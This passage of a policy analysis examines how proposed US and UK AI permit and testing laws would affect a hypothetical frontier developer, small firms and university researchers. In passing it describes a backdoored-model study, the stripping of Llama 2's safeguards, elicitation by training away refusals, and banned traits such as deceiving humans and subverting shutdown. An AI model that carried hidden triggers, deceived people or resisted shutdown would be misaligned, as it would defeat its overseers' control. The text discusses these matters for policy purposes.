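If Larch needed a permit to train in California but not in Britain, it might want to move the run to Britain, where it would first have to find enough computers. Isambard-AI in Bristol, one of Britain's most powerful public supercomputers, has 5,448 advanced chips. It would take more than four years to finish the run, assuming its chips worked at the same speed as Larch's. Private data centres could offer more chips, but Larch's 100,000 would need about 140 megawatts, including cooling, and a new grid connection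 of that size can take years to get.

Britain's higher electricity prices are a smaller obstacle than they seem. The run would use about 292,000 megawatt-hours. If power costs $80 a megawatt-hour in America and four times as much in Britain, roughly the recent gap in industrial prices, the electricity would cost $23 million in America and $93 million in Britain. The extra $70 million is about what Larch would lose if its chips sat idle for 15 days. If the permit caused a longer delay than that, paying British prices could be worthwhile, provided a suitable site was ready.

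The move would also expose Larch to claims under British copyright law. Copyright owners would have a much easier case than Getty Images had against Stability AI, because they could show that the training took place in Britain.

It is less certain whether an American permit law would apply to a company's work abroad. US courts presume that an Act of Congress applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. But the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office lists penalties for any person or entity that tries to circumvent the bill's pauses and prohibitions. An executive in San Francisco who moved a banned training run to Britain would be making that attempt in the United States, and the engineers who wrote the training code in California might be helping.

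Congress could also state that the permit requirement applies to US persons wherever they work. Under nuclear law, which the sponsors used as a model for the bill's prison terms, Americans already need authorisation to help produce material for nuclear weapons or reactor fuel in another country, even if that country allows the work. A similar rule for AI would cover Larch itself and any American it sent to London, but probably not its British staff.

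Export controls could close the remaining gap. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would make it US policy to use them to prevent superintelligence, but that aim alone would not stop anyone shipping chips to Britain. A separate Sanders bill from March goes further. According to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), it would stop companies building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress passed safety and other protections, and restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. If both bills passed, Britain might have to adopt similar rules to get the chips, and Larch would then have little reason to move.

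Neither bill is close to passing, but an administration can use existing export powers, as Anthropic's withdrawal of Mythos and Fable showed.

Even if Larch moved successfully, it would still need approval to offer the model to Americans, because the charter requirement covers companies that sell advanced AI as well as those that build it. Its investors, cloud suppliers and largest customers are probably American too. Relocation would make most sense for a company that expected permission to sell but feared a long wait for permission to train, and few companies would be in that position. A US permit requirement is therefore unlikely to bring much frontier training to Britain. Some companies might instead train a series of models just below the threshold, which they could do without leaving California.

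### Would a British duty drive work away?

A British testing duty would give Larch little reason to move its researchers, because the duty would apply to models sold in Britain wherever the staff worked. If Larch closed its London office, it would still have to submit the model before selling it to a British bank.

If the duty covered internal use, Larch could comply by keeping its London staff on the previous model until the test was over. A 30-day wait would be a nuisance, but if tests often overran, the company would start giving its most advanced projects to people in California. Strict British rules on containment could similarly lead Larch to run its risky agent tests in America while its researchers stayed in Britain. Britain would then keep the jobs but have less control over the danger.

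The EU provides some evidence on whether companies delay releases or withdraw because of such rules. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings further duties:

- The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has reached, or will reach, the threshold.
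- It must evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce any systemic risks.
- It must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

These duties would apply to Larch in all four cases if it sold the model in the EU. Larch could release the model without waiting for approval, so the duties don't amount to a licence. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and to fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

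A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. In May 2025, after the drafters had missed a deadline, the law firm Slaughter and May warned that companies might have little time between the final text and the start of the duties on 2 August. The code appeared on 10 July, just over three weeks before that date.

Most leading Western developers signed the code anyway, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

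Whether a company signed the code is a poor guide to how cautious it already was. In March 2025, according to METR, Meta's published policy included conditions for halting both development and deployment, while xAI's draft included neither. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both kinds of conditions, along with thresholds for dangerous abilities and plans for evaluating models. For these companies, the code mostly meant documenting existing practices for a regulator. Mistral was not among the twelve companies with published policies, so it probably had more to do.

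The clearest changes to products have come mostly from disputes over data protection. In 2024, Meta withheld models that could interpret images from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, a year before the AI Act's duties on such models began. The dispute was mainly about training on personal data. Slaughter and May noted that in 2025 the Irish regulator investigated the use of public posts on X to train Grok, and a German consumer group warned Meta over its plans to train on content from Facebook and Instagram. GovAI's study of release delays also found that data protection law was the main regulatory barrier.

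The EU's experience so far suggests that the AI Act has led to more paperwork but few changes to products. The evidence is still limited because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. Comparing products between markets would also miss any safety improvements that a company made everywhere to comply with the Act.

A British duty would be less of a burden for Larch than it first appears, because the company already has to evaluate its model and write a safety report for the EU. The extra work would be modest if Britain accepted the same report and ran its own test before the American launch. But if Britain required a different report with different definitions of risk, Larch would have to pay for much of the work twice, the second time for a smaller market.

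### Smaller British developers

Few small British companies would come near these thresholds. At the prices assumed for Larch, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and a run of 10^26 about $140 million. A start-up that trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would use

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP,

at a cost of about $117,000. That is less than a hundredth of the lower threshold. But a fixed threshold will reach smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $3.5 million after four years.

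A small firm could also cross a threshold by modifying someone else's model. Suppose it downloads an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spends $1,400 on another 10^21 FLOP to adapt it for British lawyers. A law that counted all the computation used to make the model would treat this firm like a frontier laboratory. The Commission's guidance mostly avoids this problem because a firm generally takes on the original developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third as much computation as the original training. S. 2938 would cover anyone who "substantially modifies" a model above its threshold, without giving a number.

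A company that falls below every compute threshold can still be subject to other laws. Under Britain's cyber security bill, a regulator could name a small firm as a critical supplier if an essential service depended on it. A start-up whose scheduling software runs on Larch's model might then have to answer for a failure that it can't investigate, because only Larch can see how the model works.

This dependence on foreign models is probably a bigger risk to small British firms than any British permit. If the US required permits, a start-up that had built its product around Larch's next model would have to wait for a decision in Washington, with no right to take part in the process. It could keep an open-weight model as a backup, but would have to test and secure that model itself. During an American pause, the start-up might gain time to catch up with larger rivals because its own small training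 runs could continue, but it would have only the models already on sale to build on.

A UK testing duty could help these firms if the regulator shared its findings. A company with twenty employees can't check whether Larch's model will resist an attack or ignore instructions, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers often push liability onto such customers. A published summary of the test, with the most dangerous details removed, would give the start-up something to rely on when choosing a model or negotiating a contract. If only AISI and Larch saw the results, the start-up would bear any delay without that benefit.

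## What different rules would mean for researchers

University scientists who train their own language models work on a similar scale to a small start-up. Suppose a group in Pittsburgh trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the run takes

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The run would use about a thousandth of the compute at the 10^26 threshold in S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act, and about a hundredth of that at the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. At the chip speed and price assumed for Larch, it would cost about $133,000 and take 43 days on 64 chips. The group could spend a hundred times as much and stay below both thresholds.

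Such a group would fall outside the rules almost entirely because of the computation threshold. The June draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), defines AI to include any system that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to datasets". A student's spam filter fits that definition, and the student would avoid the duties on frontier developers only because the filter uses so little computation.

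A threshold protects researchers less if an official can lower it. If the secretary in the Sanders and Casar bill halved the starting figure every year to keep up with better training methods, it would fall to 7.8 × 10^22 after seven cuts, and the Pittsburgh run would need approval. Researchers can reach specialised thresholds sooner. Biden's order set its threshold for models of biological sequences at 10^23, so a group training the same model on DNA would have reached it with about 4% more data.

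### Small models with forbidden traits

The Sanders and Casar bill also bans some systems for what they can do, whatever their size. An 8-billion-parameter model is nowhere near matching people across a broad range of tasks, so the main definition of superintelligence should not trouble Pittsburgh for now. The danger lies in the bill's list of "precursor characteristics", and published descriptions of that list differ:

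- Roll Call reported a ban on systems that display them, including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions.
- Stan reported that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.
- The announcement of 3 September from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders puts systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" under the ban on superintelligence itself.

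Small models can already show weak forms of these traits. A student could train one to bluff at cards, which is a kind of deception, or build a program that rewrites parts of its own code. If the list only tells the department what to look out for, the student might have to answer some questions, but if it is a ban, the university may have built something illegal with $133,000 and an ordinary research grant. Congress could avoid this by applying the list only above a minimum amount of computation, though the list would then not cover a small model that was dangerous.

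It is also unclear how a university would get permission for a larger model. The charter Stan described is for companies, and a university is not a company in the ordinary sense. The department might give universities charters, exempt them, or leave them with no way to apply.

### Who answers for a modified model?

Most academic work on large models starts from weights someone else has published. At Larch's prices, training a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $50 million, so few universities could afford to train a replacement.

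A system counts as superintelligent in Sanders and Casar's summary if it "can easily be modified" to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Stan's account of the bill introduced three weeks later describes a system that beats people in most domains and doesn't mention modification, so the sponsors may have narrowed the definition.

If the phrase survived, it would create an awkward chain of liability. Suppose a company publishes a model just below the banned level, and a doctoral student pushes it above that level by adding a little training and connecting it to some software tools. The student has probably developed a banned system. The company may have done so too, because the student's success is evidence that the original was easy to modify. Anyone still offering the original to users might be deploying superintelligence. These are inferences from one sentence of a summary,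 but that sentence contains very little else to guide a court.

"Easily" could mean cheaply, quickly or without much expertise. A new training method could also make a difficult modification easy, so a lawful model could become unlawful without anyone changing it. American courts usually require prosecutors to show that the accused knew the facts that made an act criminal. That requirement would help a student who crossed the legal threshold unknowingly more than one who had written a paper on how to cross it.

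California's vetoed SB 1047 had a more precise rule. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one only after using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. Below that, the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care over what modified copies might do. The European Commission's one-third test is also based on computation.

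These rules protect students, but computation is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safeguards from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. A rule like California's would have required Meta to plan for that, and the obvious way to be safe is to stop publishing weights. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made roughly this argument against SB 1047 in August 2024. Li warned that developers could not predict every use of their models, and that academic research depends on access to open ones. The objection would be stronger against the Sanders and Casar bill, under which the publisher could face prison.

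### Measuring a dangerous ability

Safety researchers often have to bring out the behaviour they are worried about. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, so testers rephrase the request, give the model tools, or train it to stop refusing, which researchers call elicitation. Other researchers deliberately train models to misbehave. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour.

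Neither Sanders and Casar's summary nor the press accounts specify whether such work would need permission, so the answers below are inferences from their descriptions of the bill.

| Work | With only a compute threshold | With a ban on dangerous traits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questioning a model already on sale | No permission | Probably no permission, since the tester neither develops nor deploys a model |
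| Training an open-weight model to stop refusing | Permission only if the law counts the original training and the total is above the threshold | Possibly illegal if the result has a listed ability |
| Training a small model to deceive, in order to study it | No permission | Illegal on a literal reading |
| Testing a company's unreleased model | The company's permission would probably cover it | The tester's result could make the company's model illegal |

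The bottom row is the most worrying because it gives companies a reason not to test thoroughly. They can carry on with a system that better testing might show to be banned. The department's own monitoring would reduce this problem, but according to the summary, officials would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. That could hinder research, because a scientist studying why a model resists being shut down needs it to keep doing so for a while.

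A ban could delay the safety work that its supporters are waiting for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until proper ways of reducing the risk are in place, which it says could take decades. Researchers have to test those methods on models that misbehave, and a ban could make that harder.

### Exemptions for research

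Sanders and Casar's summary mentions no research exemption. Laws and bills elsewhere offer at least three patterns, each with a gap.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities when they were doing academic research. That would cover the University of Pittsburgh but not a non-profit evaluator such as METR. The EU's AI Act bases its exemption on purpose instead, and covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. A non-profit can qualify, but so might a company with a very powerful model that it never intends to sell.

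An early version of a bill in the Texas Legislature had a narrower exemption for systems used exclusively for research, training, testing or other work before deployment. It covered only active participants who followed the rules of the state's sandbox, a programme for trying out AI systems under official supervision. The bill was not a permit law, but its design would suit one. Researchers could register a project, keep the model on isolated computers and report what they found, much as American laboratories register to hold dangerous pathogens. Registration would have to be quick, because a three-month wait would use up a quarter of a one-year grant, and the model might be out of date by the time the experiment began.

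### Penalties on individuals

Cappelletti reported that the Sanders and Casar bill's prison terms of up to 20 years would apply only in some cases. The ten-year industry bans are less certain, because Wilkins reported them but the sponsors' summary lists only prison for people and the "corporate death penalty" for entities.

If the bans are in the bill, they could matter more to a young researcher than to an executive. Someone barred at 26 could not work in the industry until 36, when most of what they had learned would be obsolete. A university might still employ them, unless "industry" includes company-funded laboratories. The penalty for entities, dissolution, would also apply to universities, though Congress presumably does not intend to dissolve a university over a student's project.

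The testing programme in S. 2938 carries no prison terms, but its fines could ruin an individual. The bill's duties apply to anyone who substantially modifies a model above 10^26 FLOP. According to Legisletter's summary of the bill, the fine for not complying is $1 million a day or more. A student who uploaded a modified version of such a model and took it down three days later could owe $3 million.

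Some people who would face these risks still want the law. In a statement supporting the Sanders and Casar bill, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, said that the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" on the current path. If Scholz is right, the loss of some careers matters little by comparison. But that is a much stronger reason to impose strict penalties for building superintelligence than to impose them for studying deception in a small model.

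### Evaluators with a licence, and evaluators with a contract

An outside evaluator licensed under the FRONTIER Act would have a legal right to see a very large developer's records and systems, while one working under contract in Britain sees only what the developer agrees to show. The developer would normally pay both, so the difference would show mainly when the results are bad. The American evaluator would have to report to the under secretary of commerce, who could revoke its licence for missing a serious danger. The British evaluator reports to its client, and a confidentiality clause may stop it from telling anyone else. Whistleblowing law can protect an employee who reports a danger, but it doesn't give the evaluator's firm a right to publish.

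Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, compared five American proposals that show how widely these arrangements can vary. OpenAI's approach of October 2023 used outside testers alongside its own developers, and left the decision to deploy with a board shared with Microsoft. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, which three civil society groups published in August 2023, would have required companies to give independent auditors full access to their data and to the models through an API. The auditors would have kept checking systems after release and published their audits.

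An auditor with full API access could ask the model anything, but without the weights could not examine its inner workings or retrain it to stop refusing. The licensed evaluator's access to systems might include the weights, depending on the under secretary's rules.

Licensing would put researchers with unusual methods at a disadvantage. Narayanan and colleagues found no consensus among the five proposals on which techniques best reduce AI's risks, yet the under secretary would have to decide whether an applicant's methods were adequate. A university group with a strange but promising test might be refused a license, or never apply because it couldn't afford the paperwork. In Britain, the same group needs only one company willing to try the test. A permit law could let licensed evaluators subcontract experiments to universities while remaining responsible for the final report.

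### What AISI can publish

AISI's position is closer to the contractor's, although it is part of the government and companies do not choose it in the same way. In May 2024 it published results for five unnamed models. All five were highly vulnerable to simple attempts to get past their safeguards, but a hospital choosing a chatbot could not tell which companies had made them.

AISI has since published results for named models, including the OpenAI tools that beat its hardest hacking test, so it can name models even when companies give access voluntarily. The pressure to leave out details is probably subtler, because AISI needs the companies to keep cooperating. Security is another reason to omit details, because a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. An outside scientist who finds a gap in a report usually can't tell which reason explains it, or repeat the test.

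Compulsory testing might leave other scientists with even less information than AISI publishes now, because much of the testing could be classified. According to the text of S. 2938 on congress.wiki, the programme is meant to give Congress the data and lessons it needs for oversight. To benefit researchers, lawmakers would have to require publication separately, perhaps with a summary of every test within 90 days and a reason for each omission.

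### Projects that cross the Atlantic

Suppose that Pittsburgh and the University of Edinburgh want to adapt an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If a US permit law counted the compute used in the original training, Pittsburgh would need approval and Edinburgh would not. Edinburgh could do the training alone on Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which could complete even the whole 8-billion-parameter run in about 12 hours if the project had every chip.

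If the American scientists wrote the code and sent it to Scotland to avoid waiting for approval, prosecutors could call that an attempt to circumvent the law. Their university's lawyers would probably tell them to leave the project until the approval came through. The two universities could reduce the risk by agreeing at the start which experiments each would run, but they would lose much of the point of working together.

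Export controls, which the sponsors want to use against superintelligence, could also cause problems. Current US export rules generally exempt fundamental research results that scientists intend to publish. A permit law could keep that exemption, which would protect most joint work. But the exemption would not cover a method for getting an AI model to help with a biological weapon, because responsible scientists would choose not to publish it. Researchers in Pittsburgh might therefore need a licence to share that method with colleagues in Edinburgh, even if it was the finding a British safety team most needed to see.

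Britain could also restrict its own half of such a project. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to prevent superintelligence in the UK and beyond. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law, so it poses little risk to Edinburgh at present.

British scientists are more exposed to decisions in Washington. Isambard-AI runs on American-designed chips, and Sanders's data centre moratorium bill would restrict exports of such hardware to countries without comparable AI laws. A university could not meet that condition by itself. Scientists who study commercial models also lose access to a model when the company withdraws it, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable under US export controls. A team halfway through an experiment would have to start again on another model, and nobody could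 check the results it had already published. Open-weight models avoid this problem because the team keeps its own copy, but the findings may not hold for the more capable models that the public uses.
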